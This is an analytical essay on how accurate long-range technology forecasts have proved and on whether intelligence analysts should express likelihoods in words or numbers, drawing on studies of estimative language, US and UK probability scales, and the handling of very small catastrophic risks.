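A few researchers have scored large sets of long-range technology forecasts, and the share they found correct ranges from 14 to 89 percent. Much of that range exists because they counted different things as a success.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) is the strictest of the larger studies. The underlying project, which Carie Mullins described in a 2012 report for the US defence secretary's office, accepted only forecasts that named a technology, an event and a time. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) gives "robotics will become more important" as an example of a statement that would fail this test. Many of the council's statements about technology would also have failed.

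Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period before or after the predicted year. For example, an event forecast in 2000 for 2010 had to happen between 2007 and 2013. By this rule, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of those eleven or more years ahead did, even though longer forecasts had more years of leeway.

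A forecast fails by this rule if the event did not happen in the window, even if it happened later. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate than those from qualitative methods, such as asking experts. But experts did better at predicting whether an event would happen at all. Forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation before anyone could score them.

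Muehlhauser gives two reasons for caution about all such percentages. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, so a 14 percent success rate might reflect wild overconfidence or predictions they knew were unlikely to come true. Researchers also usually lack a convincing baseline, such as the accuracy of a simple extrapolation, to show how hard the questions were. A forecaster could achieve a perfect record by making only easy predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed 5 billion in ten years. He was not persuaded by the baseline that Fye and colleagues used, or by the one in a later study by Mullins that his own foundation commissioned.

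In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel of technologists and futurists to judge the list, and the panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely. If Kahn and Wiener had been well calibrated, most of the innovations should have happened by the end of the century.

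Forecasters tend to score their own predictions higher than outside reviewers do. The futurist Andy Hines reports that he and his colleagues scored about 67 percent on their own past forecasts, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 percent for his. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, applied a strict standard to several well-known futurists and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent. These figures cover different people and predictions, but gaps this large are a reason to check who did the scoring.

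*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) is the most encouraging study. Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The main result depends on how one interprets those scores.

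| Rule for success | Forecasts that pass, out of 81 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Score above one half | 59 | 73% |
| Average of all scores | – | 76% |
| Score of one half or more | 66 | 81% |
| Still a promising line of research | 72 | 89% |

Even the strictest of these rules is generous. A technology counted as available if a system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use in any technologically developed country. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because armies often don't buy a weapon in quantity until they need it, which is sensible for judging what is technically feasible. It says much less about whether an enemy will have the weapon in useful numbers. (They also did the scoring about two years before the deadline, which may have made the forecasts look slightly worse than they were.)

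The list also contains nearly opposite forecasts from different authors. One was that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aerial gunship, and another was that no such guns would be available on ground or air platforms, so one of the two was bound to do well. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "it is possible, if research goes well" into a flat prediction. Their results therefore can't show whether the forecasters were more confident in the forecasts that proved correct.

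Their omissions are the larger problem for warning of catastrophe. They excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they did not count new technologies that no one on their list had forecast. A forecaster could therefore score 100 percent by their method and still miss the most important weapon. They acknowledged the gap in counting unforeseen technologies, writing that failing to foresee a technology is just as serious as wrongly predicting one.

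Some subjects seem easier to forecast than others. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for sensors, communications, cyber operations and other information technologies, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright's panel judged about 80 percent of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communication correct, and under half of those in all other fields. He explains that the falling cost and growing power of computers were already clear trends in 1967. An analyst can use such a trend to forecast how much computing a dollar will buy in ten years, but it is less reliable for forecasting what people will do with that computing. For example, the 2000 edition of Global Trends did not mention AI.

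### Experts who could see 25 years ahead

The best evidence that anyone can give useful probabilities at very long range comes from forecasts about the spread of an old technology, nuclear weapons. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Forecasters estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, and North Korea tested a weapon in 2006.

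Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate on that subject than other well-informed forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat a formula that was given in advance the rate of proliferation over each period. Tetlock's team described this success at up to 25 years as a surprise in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators. Expertise did not help with a second set of questions, on secession and changes to national borders, where the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092. Errors on those questions also grew 2.5 times as fast with time as errors on proliferation.

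The samples were small, and the team classed only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 as proliferation experts. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round any chance below 5 percent down to zero. As a result, 65 percent of all answers were zero, and the study provides almost no evidence about how well forecasters judged chances that small.

Nuclear proliferation is also an unusually favourable subject for forecasting. Nuclear weapons had existed for more than forty years, the states likely to seek them were mostly known, and programmes took years to build. The equivalent question for biology would be which governments will revive an existing weapons programme by 2050. It is much harder to predict whether a method nobody has yet invented will let a small group build a pandemic virus, and the study gives no reason to think experts could predict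 this well.

### The end of Global Trends

The U.S. intelligence community no longer publishes Global Trends. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the National Intelligence Council that produced the report, and canceled an edition the group had already drafted.

ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation gives Gabbard's reasons. ODNI stated that the group had neglected its purpose and that members of a "deep state" had used it to push a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft and concluded that it broke professional standards to promote political views that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". ODNI gave no examples.

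Paul Pillar, a former senior CIA analyst, replied in The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that hardly any other intelligence product is so far removed from current policy disputes. He argued that the reports identify problems governments may face and do not propose solutions. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, also denied that the series had a political agenda. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports that former officials told *The New York Times* the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

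Directive 203 forbids analysts from shaping an assessment to advocate a policy, but it does not require them to share the president's priorities. Gabbard had a legitimate complaint if the draft argued for particular policies, but the analysts were doing their job if it only described dangers that the administration preferred to discount. Outsiders cannot tell which is true without the text or examples from it.

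Nothing public seems to have replaced the series. An ODNI website index from July 2026 lists no edition after *Global Trends 2040*, although a classified successor would not appear there. Reviving the series would require a new team and months of work on each edition. Under the same reorganisation, IARPA was told to invest in near-term problems over long-term concepts, and the work of the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center moved to other parts of ODNI. The Ministry of Defence still publishes *Global Strategic Trends*, and its 2024 edition looks to 2055.

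Policymakers no longer have a regular publication in which analysts look beyond the next few years and set out their assumptions where outside experts can challenge them. Judging by the record of the earlier editions, a new one probably would not have forecast technology accurately.

### What an analyst can claim at 2, 10 and 20 years

For an event up to about two years away, an analyst can give a likelihood as a percentage and expect colleagues to score it. The evidence of forecasting skill is strongest over this period, provided that the event is precisely defined and its likelihood is well above zero. For example, an analyst might give a 70 percent chance that a company will sell a desktop machine for making long strands of DNA by the end of 2028.

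Analysts can still reasonably give a percentage ten years ahead for slow-moving questions with known candidates and a usable base rate, such as which states will acquire an existing weapon. Forecasts of when a new technology will arrive need a wide margin. Suppose an analyst's best guess is that a quantum computer will break today's common encryption in ten years. The margin Fye and colleagues allowed would be seven to thirteen years, and only about four in ten forecasts that far ahead fell within their margin. The analyst should therefore give that window less than even odds, unless a measured trend or other strong evidence supports it.

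At twenty years, an analyst can say which technologies look feasible, what would have to happen before they became dangerous and which groups would be able to use them. A percentage is still possible, but the analyst should show the assumption that produces it. Take an engineered virus that has a 0.2 percent chance each year of causing a million deaths. If that chance stays constant, the total over *n* years is:

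1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ

A constant yearly chance of 0.2 percent gives a cumulative chance of 0.4 percent over two years, 2 percent over ten and 3.9 percent over twenty. But if better tools triple the yearly chance after the first decade, the twenty-year figure rises to 7.7 percent. Nobody has shown that they can forecast such a change twenty years ahead, so the analyst should give the policymaker both figures and explain that the difference depends on how quickly the tools improve.

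## Choosing between words and numbers

Analysts have to express an estimated likelihood so that a policymaker understands the figure they had in mind. Official rules in Washington and London call for estimative language, a set of standard words such as "unlikely". Researchers who have tested those words on readers mostly recommend adding numbers to the words or using numbers instead.

### Two phrases that misled their readers

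In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, recalled in his 1964 essay "Words of Estimative Probability" that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what the phrase meant. Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had thought the phrase meant something much less likely. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, their figures ranged from about 20 to 80 percent, so they had agreed on the phrase while disagreeing about the odds.

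Ten years later, a similar misunderstanding preceded the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion. President Kennedy had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his most senior military advisers, to evaluate the plan to land Cuban exiles there and overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues) reports that they privately agreed the chance of success was about 30 percent. But in writing they told the president only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The person who wrote their report later explained that they had expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. He might still have gone ahead if they had told him 30 percent, but he would have known the risk.

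### Kent's table and the scales that followed

Kent's remedy was a table that gave each phrase a percentage and a margin, such as 75 percent "give or take about 12" for "probable". *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reprints the table and traces the long dispute over using numbers. Kent's figures, converted into ranges, appear below beside the two official probability scales now in use.

| Kent, 1964 | United States, Directive 203 | United Kingdom, 2025 |
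|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% |
| – | Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
| – | – | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% | – |
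| Probable: 63–87% | Likely, or probable: 55–80% | Likely, or probable: about 55–75% |
| – | Very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% |

The same estimate can require different words in different countries. An American analyst who puts a likelihood at 42 percent should write "unlikely", while a British analyst should write "realistic possibility". Kent would have written "chances about even". The American scale also has two sets of terms. ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix them and requires a disclaimer in any report that mixes them.

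The British bands leave gaps from 5 to 10 percent, 20 to 25, 35 to 40, 50 to 55, 75 to 80 and 90 to 95. Together the gaps cover 30 percentage points. An analyst who estimates 7 percent has to choose between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely", and the reader cannot tell that the analyst rounded the figure.

The gaps matter less than they seem to, because the government marks most of the edges as approximate. Analysts who think in steps of five percentage points will find a word for every figure except 50 percent, an omission that is harder to defend because an even chance is a common and useful judgement. The American bands touch, so only boundary figures are ambiguous. For example, exactly 20 percent could be "very unlikely" or "unlikely".

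### The case for each

Kent divided his colleagues into "poets", who preferred words, and "mathematicians", who wanted numbers. The poets' main objection to numbers is false precision. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) uses words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55 percent could look more exact than it is. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council wrote that numerical ratings would "imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance except the analyst's greater conviction.

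Defenders of words also point to readers' habits. Marchio cites a 1977 study by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence. Most seemed satisfied with "probably" and "likely", though they admitted that such words mean different things to different people. Writers also find words easier and more natural to produce than numbers.

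The mathematicians reply that a probability is a number even when it expresses an opinion. An analyst who writes "65 percent" is stating how strongly they believe something, not reporting a measurement. Analysts who worry about looking too exact can round the figure, give a range or explain how weak the evidence is.

Numbers also make analysts more accountable. An analyst who wrote "serious possibility" can later claim to have meant almost any probability, but colleagues can score a forecast of 65 percent against what happened. A 2011 National Research Council report, written for the director of national intelligence, urged agencies to attach numerical probabilities to their judgments whenever possible, partly to measure their accuracy over time.

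A policymaker who wants to compare threats has a further reason to ask for numbers, because words convey expected losses less precisely when a threat is improbable. On the American scale, "very unlikely" covers 5 to 20 percent. For an event that would kill a million people, the expected loss is therefore between 50,000 and 200,000 deaths, a fourfold difference. "Likely" covers a wider band, from 55 to 80 percent, but the expected loss at the top is only about 45 percent higher than at the bottom.

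### The Pentagon's trial of percentages

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried using percentages in 1976 because some of its most senior readers had asked for clearer estimates. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, and Anthony Cordesman, an official on his staff, had complained repeatedly about vague language such as "it is believed". Samuel Wilson, who became DIA's director that May, thought intelligence analysts could use numbers if weather forecasters could.

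From January, analysts on selected reports gave a percentage for the probability of a judgement and a letter, A, B or C, for their confidence in the sources. DIA then asked 750 readers of one series, the Defense Intelligence Notices, how useful they had found the percentages and letters, and 128 replied. A majority favoured the percentages, but respondents showed little enthusiasm for the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and began putting percentages on all major judgements in the notices.

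The survey is weak evidence that percentages work. Only 17 percent of the readers replied, and those who liked the experiment may have been the most likely to reply. DIA also asked for opinions but did not test whether readers understood the percentages or made better decisions with them. Many said the numbers made them more confident in the information. DIA could count that as a success, but it was also what opponents of numbers feared.

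The practice lasted at least until August 1977, and probably continued in some form for another two years. Marchio found no document that conclusively explains why it ended, but he thinks the departure of its sponsors was among the main causes. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Eugene Tighe, who succeeded Wilson, had already said he doubted that stating uncertainty explicitly "could be done or would be useful". Political crises and budget cuts also took up the agencies' attention.

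Don Mathis, a DIA analyst who wrote some of the notices, blamed insufficient training and the failure to track whether judgements proved accurate. Without such records, the agency could not show sceptics that its percentages were well calibrated. By 2015 the agency had reversed its position. A guidance note quoted in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) told analysts that DIA "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood.

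Numbers lasted longer in the Canadian unit whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes scored. Alan Barnes, as recounted by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues in *Verbal probabilities*, said his staff resisted numbers at first, especially percentages, which might look scientifically calculated. The unit instead wrote tenths beside the words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)", and the analysts got used to it. Barnes also reported that the numbers made them pay more attention to their judgements.

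### What readers understand

Wintle and colleagues tested how well people understand the words in Directive 203. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, and showed each person eight sentences from American intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the writer meant.

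Each participant saw one of four formats, assigned at random. The first group saw only the words. The second could click a link to the official scale, and the third could hold the mouse over a word to see its range. The fourth saw the range in brackets beside the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official band. For example, if a participant took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent, that range shared 10 points with the official band of 5 to 20 percent. The two ranges together covered 19 points, so the overlap was 10/19, or 53 percent.

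| Format | Average overlap with the official band | Best estimates inside the band |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 59% |
| Word with a link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Word with a pop-up range | 40% | 65% |
| Word with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only putting the range in brackets helped much. Fewer than half of the people given a link to the scale opened it at all, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight sentences. An agency that prints its scale at the front of a report should therefore expect many readers to ignore it.

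The group that saw brackets had the numerical range printed in the sentence, yet 18 percent of their best estimates still fell outside it. Participants also varied more in how they read the two "unlikely" phrases than the two "likely" ones, which is a problem for warnings about improbable threats.

A scale might work better if its bands matched what people already take the words to mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues built such scales in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* and found that people understood them better than the official American and British scales then in use. The UK government now says that academic research informed its choice of terms and ranges. But even a well-chosen band reflects how the average reader understands a word, and the minister who receives a warning may understand it differently.

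*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested whether words add anything once a forecast includes numbers. The study gave 1,202 people in Canada and the United States a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. An analyst judged it "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive, or that half would die. Some participants saw only the word, some only a range such as 60 to 90 percent, and some both. All had just seen the NATO scale that defines the words, although a quarter saw a version without the percentages.

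Among people who had seen the full scale, about 40 percent of those who read only a word gave a best estimate inside NATO's band. The figure was 69 percent both for those who saw only the range and for those who saw the word and the range. People who read only words typically estimated about 50 percent, whether the word was "likely" or "unlikely".

The scenario may have exaggerated this last result. The forecast was that "half" of the civilians would survive or die. This was the only quantity given to people who saw only words, so some of them may have answered 50 percent. Numbers still produced better agreement when the researchers excluded everyone who answered about 50, so confusion over "half" cannot explain the whole difference.

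Mandel and Irwin also warn that printing the official band beside the word can mislead readers. A reader who sees "likely (55–80%)" may think the analysts estimated the chance at 55 to 80 percent, when the figures only define "likely". The analysts might believe the chance is very close to 60 percent. Mandel and Irwin recommend giving a figure or range for the event itself and leaving out the word.

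### How much accuracy words lose

Even a reader who fully knows the scale learns less from "very likely" than from "93 percent". Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured this loss with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 Good Judgment Project volunteers made on 380 questions. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band and compared the Brier scores, which penalize error, before and after. On the American scale, 93 percent becomes 87.5 percent, which raises the penalty from 0.005 to 0.016 if the event happens.

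They repeated the exercise with seven equal bands, as in an older American scale, and then with three bands and with two. Three bands represent reports that give only high, moderate or low confidence, and two represent reports that use only "we assess" or "we judge". The table shows how much the scores worsened on average.

| Forecasters | Directive 203's bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
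|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters, the top 2% each year | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

For most forecasters, replacing numbers with the words in Directive 203 reduces accuracy by less than 1 percent. This small loss is a better argument for using words than the claim that numbers give false precision. The best forecasters lose a much larger percentage, partly because their original scores were so close to perfect. A few questions also raise their average loss, and their median loss under Directive 203 was only 1.7 percent.

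Where the bands begin and end matters as well as how many there are. Directive 203 and the older scale both have seven bands, but the lowest band on the older scale runs up to 14 percent, so a forecast of 1 percent becomes 7 percent when rounded to the band's midpoint. This rounding reduces accuracy most for forecasters who can tell small risks apart.

The study probably underestimates how much accuracy is lost in practice when analysts use words instead of numbers, because it assumes that every reader converts a word into the exact midpoint of its band. The experiments on readers show that many do not. However, the study's forecasts looked only 76 days ahead on average, and nobody knows whether a twenty-year forecast contains enough information for the rounding to matter.

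The results also count against the claim that some analysts are not suited to numbers. Forecasters whose precision was most useful tended to have had an hour of training, worked in a team and answered many questions. Education and skill with numbers made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for overall accuracy. An agency could therefore teach analysts who prefer words to use percentages, although these forecasters had volunteered for a forecasting tournament and were probably more willing than most.

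### How numbers affect decisions and estimates

If numbers create an illusion of rigour, policymakers who see them should be quicker to take risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers, and on a larger group of the public. Participants read about proposed operations, with the chances given to some in words and to others in percentages. They then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting for more information.

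One scenario was a raid to rescue hostages in Syria. In the version with words, it was "likely" that the hostages were at a certain compound and "very likely" that special forces could free them if they were. The version with numbers gave these chances as 65 and 80 percent. Among 199 officials at one military college, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers. Average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers.

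The evidence from the other 208 officials is less clear. They read three scenarios, each in an optimistic, neutral or pessimistic version, and numbers did not significantly change their support overall. Numbers did lower support for the neutral rescue mission, which the first group also saw. Members of the public were also more cautious when given numbers, so the results from all three groups fail to support the fear that percentages make people reckless.

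The researchers could not say whether the officials were weighing the risks more carefully or merely disliked acting on numbers. Numbers may have let the officials combine the risks. Multiplying 65 percent by 80 percent gives a 52 percent chance of rescuing the hostages, which is much less encouraging than "likely" followed by "very likely". The operations were risky, so doing nothing was the cautious choice, whereas for a minister deciding whether to prepare for an engineered virus, the cautious choice is to prepare. The experiment doesn't show whether a percentage would make preparation more or less likely.

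Officials were less accurate with numbers when they had to produce the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, the 208 officials answered 35 questions about world affairs, half of the group in words and half in percentages. Those who used percentages had Brier scores 6 to 14 percent worse, depending on how the researchers converted the words into figures. They chose extreme probabilities more often and were too sure of themselves. The gap was concentrated among the weakest forecasters. In the more accurate half of the group, officials did about equally well with either format.

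Friedman's more recent surveys suggest that officials are also overconfident when they use words. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* includes 13,480 judgements that officials expressed in words. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for statements that officials rated 95 percent likely. An agency should therefore train its analysts and show them their scores whether it uses percentages or words.

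### Which format suits which product

Directive 203 requires American analysts to use its terms but does not forbid adding a percentage. Individual agencies can be stricter, as DIA was. British analysts have less freedom because their standard uses words instead of numerical probabilities. Where the rules allow, the evidence supports the following choices.

| Product | Suitable format | Example |
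|---|---|---|
| Daily item about the next few weeks or months | Official word and one percentage | "Likely, about 65 percent" |
| Formal joint assessment | Official word and the analysts' own range | "Very unlikely, between 5 and 10 percent" |
| Public threat assessment | Official word, with its band in brackets every time | "Very unlikely (defined as 5–20 percent)" |
| Twenty-year outlook | Percentage with the assumption behind it | "About 4 percent if the yearly chance stays the same" |

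Daily items are the easiest place to start using numbers. DIA's readers thought expressions of uncertainty were most useful in current intelligence, and colleagues can check short-range forecasts soon enough for analysts to learn from the results. Including the official word for the probability beside the number does no harm and keeps the item consistent with other reports.

A formal assessment of a severe threat should include the analysts' own probability range, because the official range for a term is often too wide to help with a decision. If analysts believe the chance of an attack is between 5 and 10 percent, writing "very unlikely (5–20 percent)" leaves out much of what they know. They should also make clear that their range is an estimate for this event, not a definition of the term.

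Many readers of a public report have never seen the official scale and probably won't look it up. Repeating the band each time the word appears is clumsy, but it was the only format in Wintle's experiment that brought readers much closer to the intended meaning than the word alone. The phrase "defined as" should make readers less likely to mistake the band for the analysts' own range, although none of these experiments tested that wording.

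Agencies that won't print percentages can still have analysts record them in internal drafts, as the Canadian unit did. Analysts who had agreed on a phrase like "serious possibility" would then discover before publication that some of them meant 20 percent and others 80.

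## Expressing probabilities below 5 percent

The official terms are least informative at the bottom of the scale, where estimates of catastrophe often fall. The lowest British band runs from just above zero to about 5 percent, so an analyst who sees a 4 percent chance that an engineered virus will kill ten million people should write "remote chance", and a colleague who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 should use the same term. The lowest American band, "remote" or "almost no chance", starts at 1 percent, and ODNI gives analysts no term for anything lower.

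### One word for very different losses

The table shows the expected loss from an event that would kill ten million people.

| Likelihood | As odds | Expected deaths | American word | British word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 in 25 | 400,000 | Remote | Remote chance |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | Remote | Remote chance |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | None | Remote chance |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | None | Remote chance |
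| 0.001% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | None | Remote chance |

American readers may well see the same word in every row too, because an analyst who estimates a probability of 0.01 percent will probably use the nearest official term.

Differences this large can reverse a decision. Suppose a £5 billion vaccine programme would halve the deaths. At a likelihood of 1 percent, the programme saves an expected 50,000 lives at £100,000 each. At 0.01 percent, it saves an expected 500 lives at £10 million each. British transport planners value preventing a road death at roughly £2 million, and by that standard the programme is good value only at the higher likelihood.

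Intelligence analysts don't agree on what "remote chance" means. Ho and colleagues asked small groups of Canadian and British analysts how well each multiple of 10 percent, from 0 to 100, matched the phrase. The percentage that matched best averaged 23 among the Canadians and 17 among the British. The Canadians' average for "very unlikely" was 19 percent, lower than for "remote chance", although the American scale ranks "remote chance" lower.

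These averages probably overstate the problem. The analysts could answer only in multiples of ten, so they could not pick a figure inside the American band of 1 to 5 percent, and a few very high answers may have raised the averages. But the answers varied so much that some professionals must have taken "remote chance" to mean probabilities far above 5 percent. A reader who mistakes a 0.01 percent risk for a 17 percent risk overestimates the expected loss by a factor of 1,700.

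### How the time period changes the word

A risk can also move from one word to another without becoming any more dangerous. If an event has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in 20 years is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

| Period | Chance of at least one event | American word | British word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | Remote | Remote chance |
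| 5 years | 4.9% | Remote | Remote chance |
| 10 years | 9.6% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| 20 years | 18% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| 50 years | 39% | Unlikely | Realistic possibility |
| 100 years | 63% | Likely | Likely |

A threat is more likely to occur over a century than over a year, so an analyst could alarm or reassure a minister by choosing which period to report. The fairest period is the one that matters to the decision, such as the working life of a vaccine factory. Giving the yearly figure as well lets the reader check whether the choice of period has made the risk look larger or smaller.

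The calculation assumes that the yearly risk is constant and known. Suppose an analyst thinks a new weapon has a 10 percent chance of working. If it works, the risk of an attack is 10 percent a year, and if it doesn't, there is no risk. The chance of an attack this year is still 1 percent, but over 20 years it is only about 9 percent, half the figure in the table, because a weapon that doesn't work is harmless every year. Analysts should extend a yearly figure over several years only if they know what it is based on.

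### Words that sound like advice

Probability words can also influence readers by drawing attention to either the chance that an event will happen or the chance that it won't, whatever the probability. This property is called directionality. "There is some chance they will come" and "it is doubtful they will come" could both describe a 20 percent chance, but a host who hears the first is more likely to set extra places at the table.

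*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) tested how the choice between words and numbers affects trust in a forecaster. In the first experiment, 258 Canadians and Americans imagined consulting a financial adviser. Some read that a company's shares were "unlikely" to rise substantially over the next year, and others that the shares had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. They then learned that they had followed the forecast and not invested, and that the shares had either risen or fallen. Other participants read that the shares were "likely" to rise or had "about a 70% chance", and learned that they had invested.

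Participants rated the accuracy of the forecast, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how far they would trust the adviser in future. The researchers combined these ratings into a credibility score. The adviser who had given a 20 percent chance of a rise scored higher than the one who had called a rise "unlikely" when the shares rose, but lower when they fell. For high-probability forecasts, using a number or a word made no clear difference to the score.

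The second experiment, with 601 people and figures of 25 and 75 percent, produced the same pattern. Before learning the outcome, participants also rated how clearly the forecast conveyed a probability and how clearly it conveyed a recommendation, though the adviser had not made one. They rated "unlikely" as conveying a recommendation more clearly than a probability, and "about a 25% chance" as doing the reverse. On average, they said "unlikely" meant 48 percent. Collins and Mandel conclude that "unlikely" also conveyed advice more clearly than the percentage did, but one sentence in their results states the opposite.

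In Collins and Mandel's experiments, "unlikely" sounded to members of the public like advice not to invest. Policymakers may similarly take the word as advice to disregard a threat. A minister who reads that an engineered pandemic is "unlikely" may conclude that the analysts see no need to prepare, even though the analysts never wrote that and are not allowed to make such a recommendation. But the experiments used a welcome event with a probability of 20 or 25 percent. They did not test 1 percent or 0.01 percent, and policymakers may dismiss a number that small as readily as they would dismiss the word "unlikely".

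If the pattern holds for very small risks, analysts who care about their reputations have a reason to prefer words. Ninety-nine times in 100, a catastrophe with a 1 percent chance won't happen, and the analyst who called it "unlikely" will look slightly better than the one who gave a number. Giving a number protects the analyst's reputation only if the catastrophe happens. Collins and Mandel recommend numbers for forecasts and reasoned arguments for advice.

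### "We cannot rule out"

Analysts who find "remote" too dismissive can write "we cannot rule out" instead. The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), an estimate of the country's nuclear programme, defined this phrase, along with "we cannot dismiss" and "we cannot discount", as referring to "an unlikely, improbable, or remote event" whose consequences made it worth mentioning.

The phrase at least indicates that the event would be serious, which ordinary likelihood terms do not. But it covers a wide range of probabilities. The council's 2007 scale had no percentages, but on the current American scale the terms from "remote" to "unlikely" cover 1 to 45 percent. Over that range, the expected loss from an event that would kill ten million people runs from 100,000 to 4.5 million deaths.

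One of the estimate's key judgements shows how little the phrase conveys in practice. The National Intelligence Council wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had acquired from abroad, or would acquire in the future, a nuclear weapon or enough fissile material for one. The council judged with moderate-to-high confidence that Iran had not obtained enough material, but it gave no likelihood or end date for a future acquisition. Its analysts could grade a small probability when they chose to. Elsewhere in the estimate, they judged it "very unlikely" that Iran would be technically able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon as early as late 2009.

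*The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a CIA study, traces such wording to a habit of looking for the single most likely answer, which draws attention away from severe but improbable outcomes. It cites Friedman and Zeckhauser, who searched 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates and found only one that set several outcomes side by side and gave each a rough probability. That 1990 estimate, on the crisis in the Soviet Union, listed the most likely outcome first but discussed it no more than the others. An analyst could use the same layout to list an improbable catastrophe separately, with its own probability.

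Directive 203 does not list "cannot rule out" among its terms for likelihood. The UK government objects to "might" because it implies a judgement without making clear what that judgement is, and the same objection applies to "cannot rule out". A sentence such as "We put the chance below 1 percent, but it would kill millions" conveys the same concern and gives the reader an upper limit on the probability.

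### The National Risk Register's finer scale

The British government already divides small probabilities more finely when it plans for emergencies. Its National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious dangers to the country, from floods to terrorist attacks. The current edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (July 2026), gives each risk a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact.

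The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) matched its likelihood scores to the intelligence scale. Emergency planners use different labels for the same bands, as in the Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), which ranks risks in one English county.

| Score | Chance | Intelligence label | Staffordshire's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Remote chance | Very low |
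| 2 | 0.2–1% | Remote chance | Low |
| 3 | 1–5% | Remote chance | Medium |
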